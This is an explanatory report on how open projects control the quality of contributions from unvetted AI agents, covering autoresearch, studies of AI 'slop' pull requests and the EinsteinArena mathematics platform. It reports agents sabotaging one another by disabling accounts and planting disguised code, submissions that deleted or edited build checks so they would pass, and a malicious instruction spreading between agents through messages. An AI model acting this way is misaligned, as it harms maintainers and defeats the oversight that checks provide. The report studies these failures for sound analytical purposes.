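# Quality control when many unvetted AI agents contribute to a shared project

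## What is an open project of AI agents, and why is its quality hard to control?

An open project is one that accepts submissions from anyone, without selecting contributors first. Open-source software is the familiar example. Anyone can propose a change to a program through a pull request, which stays open until a maintainer (a person with authority over the project) merges or closes it. Some of these contributors are now AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) defines an agent as a system that runs on a large language model and has a goal and the tools to pursue it. The agent plans, breaks the goal into steps, runs code, queries databases and catches some of its own errors. Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and could take responsibility for it.

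An agent can contribute code, a proof, an experimental result, a bug report or a review of somebody else's work. Quality control means rejecting misleading, redundant or harmful contributions while still accepting useful ones. It is hard here because the contributors are unvetted, meaning nobody in the project has checked what they can do, what instructions they have, or what their operators want.

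### Where the idea comes from

Projects have taken work from strangers for decades. SETI@home, a volunteer-computing project, divided recordings from radio telescopes among home computers, which searched them for signs of alien transmissions. The project's own software determined what the volunteers' computers did. Wikipedia lets almost anyone change an article and relies on other editors to undo bad changes, while open-source projects usually review changes before merging them. Wikipedia editors and programmers choose their own tasks, but a plausible article or patch used to take a person hours, which limited the number of contributions. Agents can also choose their own tasks, and they work in a small fraction of the time.

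In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was by then working independently, proposed opening machine-learning research to agents in this way. He had just released autoresearch, a 630-line script that has one agent improve the training of a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent reads the training code, forms a hypothesis (such as trying a different learning rate), edits the code, trains for about five minutes and checks the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the old code and tries something else. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that over two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

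Karpathy wrote that the next step was to make the loop "asynchronously massively collaborative for agents". The version of his post quoted in adlrocha's *Auto-research* adds "think: SETI@home style". The script emulated one PhD student, and he wanted to emulate a research community. In *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, an episode of the podcast No Priors from the same month, he sketched a design in which an untrusted pool of workers on the internet searches for improvements and a trusted pool checks them. He thought this was feasible because someone may have to try 10,000 ideas to find a good one, while the project only has to check that one. He compared it to Folding@home, where a low-energy shape for a protein is hard to find but easy to confirm. SETI@home fits the argument less well, because when a volunteer's machine reports that it found nothing,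 the obvious way to check is to run the analysis again. Karpathy also said that he had not yet found a design that satisfied him. Baggio, one of the makers of autoresearch@home, soon announced a version that any agent on the internet could join.

### The life of one contribution

An agent that joins such a project first reads the shared memory, the common store of accepted results and notes, to learn the current best result and what others have tried. It then picks something to do, and it may duplicate another agent's work, because agents that run on the same model and read the same notes tend to have the same idea. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that came online together created a code branch with exactly the same name. Shared memory is supposed to prevent this, but it can only do so if agents record what they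 are about to try as well as what they have finished. Unplanned repetition is wasteful when nobody compares the results, but replication, in which somebody independently repeats a piece of work to see whether the result recurs, is one of the best checks there are.

Next the agent does the work and writes up a claim, for instance that a certain edit lowers the loss. Misleading work can enter at this step even when the agent doesn't lie. Suppose none of 700 edits makes a real difference. Measured loss still varies a little from run to run, so an agent that keeps whatever scores better will keep some of those edits and report each as an improvement. A user on autoresearch's discussion page raised a related worry, that so many experiments would in time "spoil" the validation set, because the surviving edits would be the ones that suit the quirks of that particular text. adlrocha reports that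 Karpathy acknowledged the risk. His 20 improvements carried over to a larger model, which is some evidence that they were not flukes of this sort, but an agent in an open project may submit its claim without such a second test.

Longer pieces of research can go wrong in more ways. *Position* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two open-source systems that automate research. The evaluation found that the systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics, and chose which results to report after seeing them. All four faults were easy to overlook in the finished paper, and finding them required the logs and code.

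A verifier, meaning any program or procedure that decides whether a claimed result holds, might then retrain the model with the edit and measure the loss again. This requires running a stranger's code, which can do harm before anyone has accepted the edit. Karpathy raised the same problem in the interview and thought it could be solved. Text can also be harmful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a malicious instruction copied itself from agent to agent through ordinary messages. A shared memory that every new agent reads would be a convenient place to leave such an instruction.

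If the claim passes, the project stores it so that other agents can build on it. VentureBeat reported that on a peer-to-peer network running a version of autoresearch, one agent found that a certain way of setting a model's starting weights cut the loss by 21%. Within hours, 23 other agents had worked the idea into their own hypotheses. A false result that got past the verifier could spread the same way.

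### What a developer's own team has

A project with many agents is not open if one party runs them all. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same prompt. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The swarm that ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found 266 flaws. Anthropic knew every agent's instructions because it had written them. It also operated all 45 agents, so when something looked odd, there was a single party to ask, and that party could fix it.

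The instruction file could also determine when the work ended. One summary of Karpathy's file, *karpathy/autoresearch*, lists a five-minute limit on each run and an order never to stop, but Kahn reports that the file includes a criterion for stopping. Either way, one person sets the rule and can switch the agent off. In an open project, each operator sets a separate rule, and many may tell their agents never to stop. The maintainers can reject what those agents submit but cannot shut them down.

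Knowing who operates an agent makes a large difference, even when the work is almost entirely automated. Willison describes a pull request to Liquid, Shopify's open-source software, with 93 commits (saved changes) that came out of around 120 automated experiments. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive and the creator of Liquid, submitted it, so anyone who doubts one of the commits knows whom to ask. Reviewers would need to read the same commits quite differently if they came from an account opened the day before.

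Mo makes this the centre of her argument. She holds that science accepts explanations from people because people can answer questions, lose their good name and face sanctions, and that none of this applies to an agent. This seems right about agents, but an operator can do all three, and Mo herself wants a human to stay accountable for each AI contribution. In an open project, however, there may be no link from an agent to its operator. A project can keep a reputation for each contributor, which is a score or record of past conduct used to decide how far to trust the next submission. But an operator can escape a bad record by opening a new account after every failure, or outvote everybody else by opening a thousand accounts at once. The latter is called a Sybil attack.

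### Incompetence, bad instructions and malice

A maintainer can see the same false claim for different reasons. Suppose the claim is that an edit lowers the loss by 2%, when it actually has no effect. The agent may have misread its log. Or it may have read the log correctly but rerun the edit until one run came out well, because it was instructed to climb the leaderboard. Or its operator may have invented the figure.

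Incompetence, badly specified goals and malice need different remedies. Tests, clearer error messages and better models help with incompetence, and an honest operator will welcome the correction. A better model won't fix a badly specified goal and may pursue it more effectively, so somebody has to change the instruction or the reward that led the operator to give it. Against malice, the project needs isolation, limits on access and some barrier to creating identities, because a hostile operator will study the tests and write something that passes. But treating everyone as hostile drives away people whose agents were merely clumsy.

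It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour what caused it. Anthropic gave three copies of one model the same job, moving a program to a new programming language, but named a different target language for each and did not mention the others. The agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that killed rival processes in a loop, and deployed code disguised as another agent's. No operator had asked for sabotage. The conflict arose because the three instructions could not all be carried out, but somebody who found the disguised code in a project would reasonably call it an attack.

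### Making is cheap and checking is not

Maintainers use the word "slop" for AI-generated work that looks plausible but has little value and takes more effort to review than to make. This complaint is compatible with Karpathy's claim that a good contribution is hard to find but easy to check, because maintainers have to deal with every submission, and producing something that merely looks good takes almost no effort.

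Let *c* be the time one check takes, and let *p* be the base rate, the share of incoming contributions that are sound. Even with a verifier that never errs, the project needs an average of *c*/*p* of checking time for each sound contribution it accepts. Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements in about 700 attempts. If it had submitted every attempt for someone else to check, that person would have needed 35 five-minute runs, or nearly three hours, for each improvement. The agent did its own filtering, so the checks ran on Karpathy's hardware. When an agent skips the filtering, the project has to do the checking, and the agent's operator may never notice the extra work.

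Five minutes is also unusually short for a check. Google DeepMind describes agents as "conjecture machines" that produce hypotheses in abundance, while testing a hypothesis in most sciences still takes laboratories, money and time for cells to grow. The company says the gap between proposing and validating is widening in most disciplines, and this admission carries some weight because it builds such agents. Formal mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. Even there, Thang Luong, who led one of the company's mathematics projects, expects "proof indigestion", since somebody still has to read and absorb the results.

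The prediction that the gap will grow is easier to believe than estimates of how fast, which are guesswork. Mo calculates that it could widen by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in five years, assuming that agents' abilities double every four to seven months while human capacity to verify stays the same. But the doubling she uses measures the length of task an agent can complete, not the number of contributions, let alone bad ones, and machines can do part of the checking.

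### Why good agents are not enough

Hammond and colleagues argue that the problem need not fade as agents improve. They call an agent aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of whoever it works for. An aligned agent can still do harm if its operator is malicious or if the agent is incompetent. They make the stronger claim that even capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar goals can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes. The claim is only that such outcomes are possible, so a maintainer cannot use it to predict how often they will occur.

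In a simple demonstration of the mechanism, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on a convention of pulling over to the left. Each rule was sensible on its own, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Two agents that follow different but sensible conventions for naming files or reporting errors could spoil a shared codebase in a similar way.

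GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with a common goal to become rarer as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about agents whose interests diverge. An assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later, helps that user but keeps everyone else from getting a table. Reviewers' time in an open project can be overused in the same way, because each operator gains a little from one more submission, but that submission leaves less review time for all of them.

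Newer models do not remove the difficulty either. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the decisive facts. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups went wrong in discussion.

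Agents from different operators may also be less independent than they look. Many run on one of a few underlying models, so they are prone to correlated errors, where several agents make the same mistake. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than its own did, since they will have different histories and instructions. An open project may therefore have less of this problem than a developer's team. But an agent reviewing work by another agent that runs on the same model may well miss a mistake for the same reason the other agent made it.

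## What has happened to open-source software since agents began contributing?

The longest record of unvetted agents at work comes from open-source software, because GitHub, which hosts much of it, keeps a public history of pull requests and their outcomes. The first signs were complaints. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a chronology of events in open source, lists a pull request of 13,000 AI-generated lines that maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected in November 2025. It also notes that pull requests to Excalidraw, a drawing tool, doubled from the third quarter of that year to the fourth. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said that some now get hundreds at one time. Many of the senders cannot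 answer a maintainer's follow-up questions.

Complaints come from projects that have had problems with agents' contributions, so they don't show how common those problems are. Two research groups have since tried to measure this.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature and actively maintained repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). The researchers had noticed that maintainers often rename or tag pull requests they consider worthless, so they looked for titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", and for labels such as "slop" and "rejected ai". The search returned 1,959 pull requests. One researcher checked them by hand and removed 173 false matches, some from projects where "slop" means something else. That left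 1,786 pull requests, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

The sample contains five or fewer a month until the summer of 2025, then 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and a high of 342 in May 2026. The count then levelled off, with 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data end.

Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any labelled pull requests, and half of those 76 had four or fewer. Two repositories received 42% of the 1,786 labelled pull requests: transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, with 454, and click, a library for writing command-line programs, with 291. The labelled pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which opened only one, although one account opened 52. If GitHub had banned every account straight after its first labelled pull request, 1,074 of the 1,786 would still have arrived.

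The median agent pull request has one commit, touches two files and adds 33 lines. Raskin and colleagues compared this with a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools existed and found the same medians for commits and files, so size alone is not enough to identify slop.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786, or 0.6%. They closed nearly all the others, half of them within about six and a half hours, though the mean was just over three days because a few stayed open much longer. In the older study, projects merged about 85%. The difference is mostly due to how the sample was selected, since a maintainer who writes "slop" on a pull request has usually already decided to reject it. Time to closure doesn't measure effort, because a pull request that stayed open for six hours may have taken somebody ten seconds or half an hour to handle.

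A maintainer's label also doesn't prove that a machine wrote the code, because inexperienced people write pointless changes too. The senders disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Maintainers pointed to a signature or message left by an AI tool in only seven cases. About 4% of senders protested, and some insisted that they had used no AI. Raskin and colleagues take the low number of protests as some reassurance that the labels are right, but this is weak evidence because somebody whose agent submits a change and moves on will not come back to argue.

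The count can also be too low, because it leaves out projects that use other words or close pull requests without labelling them, as well as anything deleted before the search. Seven pull requests disappeared during the study. The three therefore treat their total as a lower bound. They also concede that part of the rise may come from maintainers adopting the word "slop", which their data cannot separate from an increase in slop itself. The timing does fit the arrival of tools that can find an issue, write a patch and submit it with almost no human involvement.

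### The reasons maintainers gave

Raskin and colleagues then read the discussion under each pull request and sorted the stated reasons. One pull request could have several. These are the commonest reasons from maintainers, with the counts for all 76 projects and for the 74 that remain without transformers and click:

| Reason | All projects | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
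| Breaks the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change makes no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Change adds nothing of value | 92 | 73 |
| Breaks the general contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicates another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Does not fix the underlying problem | 64 | 56 |
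| Build fails | 42 | 40 |

Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers gave no reason for closing most of the pull requests, but they count only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the sample. This is still the most common category. Most of the unexplained closures come from the two largest repositories, which fits the researchers' guess that maintainers stop giving reasons once they have seen enough of these pull requests, though a project may also have a rule against replying.

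Maintainers cited build failures 42 times, far less often than they said that a change made no sense or added nothing. A build is the automatic step that turns source code into a working program, and a project can reject a change that fails it without anybody reading the change. The true number of failures could be higher, because a maintainer may give only the first reason that comes to mind. But it takes somebody who knows the project to spot much of what these maintainers objected to, and automatic tests would miss a good deal of it.

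Some of the senseless changes recognisably result from badly specified goals. In one project, the sender had removed the configuration for the automatic checks, and the build then passed. In another, the sender had edited the file that controls the checks. Either change would fulfil the instructions of an agent told only to get the checks to pass.

Redundancy was also common. Besides the 76 duplicates, 18 pull requests addressed an issue that somebody had already fixed, and 15 took over an issue that the project had assigned to someone else. Two-thirds of the sample linked to an issue in the project's own tracker, but such a link doesn't reliably indicate quality, partly because the issue may be slop too. The analyst firm RedMonk describes a case at tldraw, a drawing tool. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, had used AI to write issues, some of which were based on hallucinations. Contributors fed those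 issues to their own AI tools, which produced pull requests to match.

"Looks AI to me" differs from the other reasons for rejection because it is a guess about where a change came from, not a judgement of the change itself. Maintainers gave this reason 117 times and bots another 54. One project's bot asks anyone who is human and has tested the change to add a screenshot or video. Some of the rejected changes may have been useful, but nobody has gone back to test them.

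### What maintainers estimate

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, surveyed contributors and maintainers. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026), the Foundation's own account of the survey from October 2026, estimates that 25% of incoming pull requests are low-quality and AI-generated, and 31% on large projects. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 234 people took part and "large" means more than 50 contributors. That article describes the pull requests as low quality *or* AI-generated, which would include good work by agents, so the Foundation's narrower wording is safer.

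These are impressions from the people who handle the queue, rather than a count of pull requests. The figure for large projects also rests on only some of the 234 answers. The respondents chose themselves, since the Linux Foundation opened the survey to contributors and maintainers generally and offered a discount on its training courses as thanks. People fed up with slop and people enthusiastic about AI both had a reason to reply.

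If a quarter of pull requests are slop and all the rest are sound, the slop would add a third to the checking time for each accepted contribution. On large projects it would add about 45%. That is less overwhelming than the complaints suggest, but it assumes that each check takes as long as it used to, and 64% of maintainers on large projects said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. Carter attributes this to submissions that look clean at first but lack proper tests or don't fit the program's design. Most maintainers also reported more contributions overall. Burnout is now the main worry for maintainers on large projects, while those on smaller ones still worry most about code quality.

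In the survey, 61% of contributors said they review AI-assisted code line by line and test it fully before submitting, and 5% admitted to little or no review. About one in five said they never disclose their use of AI. The contributors and the maintainers could both be telling the truth, because somebody who sends dozens of unread patches is unlikely to fill in a survey about open-source practice.

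### Invited and uninvited agents

Agents also produce code that people want. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) cites estimates that adoption of coding agents on GitHub is close to 30%, and 76% among new projects. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) studied 151 repositories whose developers say they use generative AI. It found no general increase in code churn, the amount of code that developers keep changing, despite a common fear that such code would need constant rewriting. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 77% of maintainers used AI tools themselves, for example to catch bugs. By April 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said that the project had stopped getting slop security reports and was getting ever more good ones, nearly all made with the help of AI.

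But an agent working in its operator's own repository has advantages over one that contributes uninvited to a stranger's project. The operator picks a task worth doing, knows how the program fits together, can discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them, and can often merge the result. A high merge rate there mostly means that operators are satisfied with what they asked for. Tobias Lütke's pull request to Liquid, a program he created, belongs to this group even though an agent did most of the work. When an agent contributes to a stranger's project, the maintainers did not choose the task, may not want the change, and see whatever the operator failed to filter out. A merge rate that pools both kinds of pull request could therefore be high even if the uninvited work were nearly worthless, because most of the pull requests were the invited kind.

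Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) partly separate them in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests made to 294 widely used projects from 2023 to 2025, and removed accounts whose names marked them as bots. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024 and projected it into 2025 to estimate what would have happened without a surge in AI-assisted contributions. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than projected, about 520 extra a week in total, and the share they merged was 1.06% lower than projected. Among one-time contributors, who had submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a repository, the merged share was 18.18% lower than projected, at about 41% instead of about 50%.

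The gap between one-time and recurring contributors is what one would expect if uninvited agents were causing trouble, but the method cannot identify AI-written code. The measured effect includes anything else that changed in 2025. For instance, maintainers who had grown suspicious of strangers would merge fewer of their pull requests even if the quality had stayed the same. There was also no comparison group, because no set of similar projects was untouched by AI. The effect sizes are also hard to reconcile. The merged share fell by 3.45% among recurring contributors and 18.18% among one-time contributors, but by only 1.06% overall, although the mix of the two groups barely changed. This may be because each figure comes from a separate projection, but the mismatch is a reason to trust the directions of the effects more than their sizes.

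In 2025, the extra pull requests in these projects came mainly from recurring contributors, at least on average. Recurring contributors sent about 497 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. One-time contributors sent about 25 across 294 projects, or about one extra pull request per project every twelve weeks. Afroz and colleagues give the example of Kibana, which averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. Kibana is made by the company Elastic, so much of that growth may come from staff who use agents on their own software. The data stop before 2026, however, when the labelled slop in Raskin and colleagues' sample rose most.

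These totals also show that the two measures of slop are far apart. The 294 projects received roughly 7,800 pull requests a week over the three years, so the survey's estimate of a quarter would mean nearly 2,000 slop pull requests a week. Raskin and colleagues found fewer than 80 labelled pull requests a week across 10,000 repositories in July 2026. Part of the gap must come from the many projects that don't label slop. The survey's respondents may also have been thinking only of pull requests from outsiders, which are a small share of the total, or they may have overestimated because bad pull requests are easier to remember. The true share could lie almost anywhere between the two measures.

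### What projects have tried

Most projects have no written rule on AI contributions. Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 of the most popular repositories and found 118 with a policy on AI. Policies were more common among the Linux Foundation's survey respondents, of whom 35% said their project has a policy permitting AI-assisted contributions, 10% said it has a ban, and 32% said it has no policy and no plan for one. The two results need not conflict, because people who answer a survey about AI probably come from projects that have thought about it, and a search of standard files will miss rules kept elsewhere.

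Of the 118 policies, 51% welcome AI, 27% permit it without encouraging it, and 22% discourage or forbid it. Immich, a program for storing photographs, asks people not to open pull requests generated by a language model, saying that such code tends to need a lot of back-and-forth. Mastodon, the social network, discourages AI because it wants to reinforce human interaction, so better code would not address its objection.

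About half of the policies (51%) require contributors to disclose AI use so that reviewers know what to look for. Many of these are vague about when the requirement applies, using words such as "significant" or "meaningful". PicoClaw's policy is more precise, with three levels that run from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems, addresses agents directly and asks them to identify themselves in the title of a pull request in return for "expedited processing". Where disclosure mainly leads to rejection, a disclosure rule penalizes only the operators who follow it. The 14% disclosure rate among labelled pull requests can't show how well such rules work, because many projects have no such rule and an admission of AI use may itself have prompted the label.

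The most common requirement, found in 74% of the policies, is that a human review the work and take responsibility for it. The policy for uv, a tool for managing Python software, requires a person who understands the change and explicitly bars autonomous agents from contributing. The policy for Ghostty, a terminal program, bars people from contributing if they cannot explain their changes without AI. These rules restore the accountability that Mo found missing in agents. But maintainers can't see whether anybody read the code before it arrived, and asking questions to find out takes up the same scarce time.

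There is little evidence on whether any of these policies work. The two repositories with the most labelled pull requests have different rules. Click does not allow generative AI at all, according to the reason its maintainers gave for closing one pull request. Under its policy, transformers welcomes AI-assisted contributions if people coordinate, limit and verify them. Both received hundreds of pull requests that their maintainers called slop, from 256 and 298 different accounts, and merged none of them. Either project may have adopted its rules in response to such pull requests, and nobody knows how many more would have come without the rules. Still, a written rule evidently doesn't keep out people who haven't read it, or whose agents ignore it. It does give maintainers a quick reason to close a pull request, and they used it 141 times in the sample.

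Afroz and colleagues asked 229 practitioners which measures they would be likely to adopt. Stricter automatic tests were the most popular, at 73%, and 71% would close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them. Sixty-seven percent would require contributors to show that they understand their own changes, and 63% would require disclosure. Only 39% would require a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. These answers reflect what people find acceptable, and measures that take little effort did well. GitHub has meanwhile given maintainers ways to cap or switch off outside pull requests.

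Stricter rules can do harm that merge rates don't measure, because open-source projects find future maintainers among the strangers who send a first, often clumsy, patch. On a mailing list for open-source mentors that Afroz and colleagues studied, one organisation reported blocking contributors for the first time in ten years, and another had stopped assigning issues. One mentor explained that mistakes in a patch used to show reviewers what a newcomer had misunderstood and needed to be taught, but language models now hide those gaps. Hora and Robbes also warn that the new limits may discourage legitimate contributors, but leave the question of how many to future research.

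## What have research platforms open to any agent produced?

In 2026 several groups built research platforms designed for agents from the start. Unlike open-source maintainers, who had to fit agents into rules and tools meant for people, these groups could decide in advance what an agent may submit and how to check it. The best documented platform is EinsteinArena, where a program scores every submission. The other groups have published little beyond their platforms' designs and counts of activity.

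### How EinsteinArena works

Together AI, a company that hosts AI models, and researchers at Stanford University opened EinsteinArena on 19 March 2026. By May it listed 15 mathematics problems. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) write in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that they took these from the collection Google DeepMind had used for its coding agent AlphaEvolve. In each, an agent has to find an object, such as an arrangement of points or a list of numbers, that scores better than the best one known. Every problem has a verifier, a leaderboard and a forum, and agents can download the leading solutions and build on them.

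Any agent can join by solving a small puzzle, and Bianchi and colleagues do not ask who operates it. The server sends a random value, and the agent looks for a number that, combined with that value and put through a standard scrambling function, gives an output beginning with *k* zero bits. The search takes about 2^*k* tries on average, which is little computation for one account but a lot for thousands. Solving the puzzle doesn't prove that a participant is an AI agent, because a person can write a short script to do it. James Zou, one of the platform's makers, nevertheless presented it as proof in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026).

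Agents submit data rather than programs. The platform runs its own verifier on the data in an isolated environment, which avoids most of the danger that Karpathy saw in running strangers' code. Because the verifiers are public, an agent can test thousands of attempts on its operator's hardware and submit only the one that works. A bad submission uses some computer time, but no maintainer has to review it. A solution must beat the leader by a minimum margin to take first place, so that rounding errors don't change the rankings.

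Forum posts get a much weaker check. The model Llama Guard screens them for harmful content before they appear, but it would not catch a mistaken claim about geometry. Such a claim can waste another agent's time, but it cannot put a false result on the leaderboard.

Bianchi and colleagues give no total for the number of agents. In the organisers' April announcement, *EinsteinArena* (2026), Together AI counts 17 agents on one problem and more than 10 on another, and thanks nine by name. This suggests dozens of agents rather than thousands. At least some had capable operators, who have since published their agents' code or solutions under their own names. Nobody selected the operators, but a list of hard mathematical problems probably put off many of those who send slop to open-source projects. This is hard to tell because the platform discards any submission that does not improve on the agent's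 own best score, so the base rate of poor submissions is unknown.

### From 593 spheres to 604

The best-known result concerns the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, it is six. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In other dimensions, a valid arrangement of n spheres proves that the kissing number is at least n. In dimension 11, the largest known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov found one with 592 in 2022 and AlphaEvolve found one with 593 in 2025.

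An arrangement of 594 spheres is either valid or not, and a yes-or-no answer would give an agent nothing to improve on. EinsteinArena therefore scores the total overlap. If the spheres have radius 1 and their centres *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ lie at distance 2 from the origin, the score is

C = Σ_{i<j} max(0, 2 − ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖),

and the arrangement is valid exactly when C = 0.

Early on, an agent called CHRONOS made small improvements to arrangements that were far from valid. An agent called Gradient then found a different arrangement with a total overlap of 0.156, and several agents spent a long time refining it. On 8 April, alpha_omega_agents submitted a new arrangement that scored 0.0119. Other agents downloaded it and reduced the overlap by many orders of magnitude.

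KawaiiCorgi, another agent, found the score awkward to optimise. Two of these spheres just touch when the inner product of their centres is 2, so the agent minimised the squared differences from 2, which is a much easier calculation. The overlap fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent then saw that most of the inner products were very close to small whole numbers, and adjusted the arrangement to make them exact. This produced a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

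This is good evidence that agents from different operators can build on one another's work. The evidence is strongest for the final steps, where the submissions all had the same 17,088 pairs of spheres in or near contact, which would be very unlikely if the agents had worked separately. The longer family tree of submissions is less certain, because Bianchi and colleagues reconstructed it from similarity on 140 numerical features, with a cut-off they chose by hand, and similar solutions need not be copies. The agents did not have to be willing to help rivals, because the platform publishes the leading solutions regardless.

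The open participants raised the record from 593 to 594. Bianchi and colleagues write that they then "had agents build on their result" to reach 604. These agents got to 600 fairly easily using KawaiiCorgi's rounding method. One agent then found that all the solutions from 594 to 600 shared a core of 496 spheres, kept that core, and added 108 spheres whose coordinates include multiples of √2. So ten of the eleven new spheres came from work the organisers started, although that work relied on the open participants' discoveries. Together AI describes all of this as one continuous collaboration in its announcement, which gives the open platform somewhat too much credit.

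The record may also have been easier to beat than its age suggests. In HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, published before the new result, Ganzhinov called the bound in dimension 11 quite weak and expected it to pass 600.

The result looks secure. Bianchi and colleagues print formulas for all 604 centres, so anyone can check the 182,106 pairs with a short program. Other researchers treat it as the record. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) credits EinsteinArena with 604, and *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) credits it with a record in dimension 11. These citations don't verify the result, but Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that a separate multi-agent system, the Station, later reported exact arrangements of 604 spheres as well.

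### The other ten records

Bianchi and colleagues claim new best results on 11 of the 15 problems. Together AI had also announced 11, but only nine problems are on both lists. Together AI's list includes two packing and point-placement problems, and the later list from Bianchi and colleagues has the Erdős minimum overlap problem and the second autocorrelation inequality instead.

The 11 improvements vary widely in size. Five beat the previous best by less than 0.002%. For example, the score for packing 21 circles into a rectangle rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. Three others improved by 0.1% to 0.25%. Only the kissing number, a problem about polynomials and one about prime numbers improved by more than 1%. A small gain can still be real progress, particularly where the old solution was already close to the best possible, but many of these records come from numerical refinement rather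 than a new idea.

The largest gain, 8%, is also the most doubtful as a discovery. In the prime number problem, agents look for a list of numbers that proves a lower bound on how densely primes occur, relative to a standard estimate. Pafnuty Chebyshev obtained a bound of 0.92129 by hand in the 1850s, and the agents raised it to 0.99490. But the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, already gives the exact value, 1. Bianchi and colleagues say this problem has substantially better human solutions, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that all 11 results beat every earlier solution by humans or AI.

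The second autocorrelation inequality is a better example of agents taking turns. The task is to find a non-negative function *f* whose autoconvolution *f* ⋆ *f*, roughly the function blended with itself, is as flat as possible. A perfectly flat one would score 1. Agents approximate *f* by a staircase, and more steps allow a closer fit. Earlier AI systems had used 50,000 steps and scored about 0.961. Together AI's own agent doubled the number of steps, and agents from four other operators refined the result to 0.962214. One of those agents, ClaudeExplorer, then used 400,000 steps and reached 0.962643. Part of this gain came from doing a larger calculation.

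According to Together AI, a student also gave ClaudeExplorer suggestions and advice while it did the more tedious coding. The organisers' agents set the record on the Erdős problem, and the outside agents had not beaten it by April despite 22 constructions and 37 forum threads. SimpleTES, a system outside the platform, later beat it. The 11 results therefore come from outside agents, the organisers' agents and people, and nobody has reported how much each contributed.

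### Faults in the verifiers

Bianchi and colleagues chose problems whose solutions were easy to check, but they still frequently had to repair their verifiers, which accepted invalid solutions or failed on very large numbers. The most important repair was to the kissing-number verifier. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it cannot distinguish two spheres that overlap by 10⁻⁵⁰ from two that just touch. As the agents neared a solution, the organisers rewrote the verifier overnight, and eventually had it calculate with 80 digits. Without the repair, the leaderboard could have listed a record for an arrangement whose spheres slightly overlapped.

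Some of the checks remain approximate. In the prime number problem, a condition must hold for every value of *x* from 1 upwards, but the verifier tests only ten million random values from a limited range. A list of numbers that breaks the condition at an untested value could still receive a high score. Anyone using the result as mathematics would need to prove separately that the condition holds.

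Bianchi and colleagues say that agents optimise aggressively against the score, and conclude that verifiers should be public and reproducible. Publishing a verifier helps both honest agents and dishonest operators find its faults. It works here mainly because the solutions are public too, so rivals who lose first place have a reason to inspect the solution that replaced theirs.

Bianchi and colleagues also worry that a public leaderboard may favour quick gains over ideas that take longer to pay off. Several agents spent a long time polishing Gradient's arrangement, which turned out to be a dead end. But alpha_omega_agents abandoned it for a new one under the same incentives, so chasing scores evidently did not prevent a larger step, though it may have delayed it. They also note that a forum thread of failed attempts is useful only if agents explain why the attempts failed.

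### autoresearch@home

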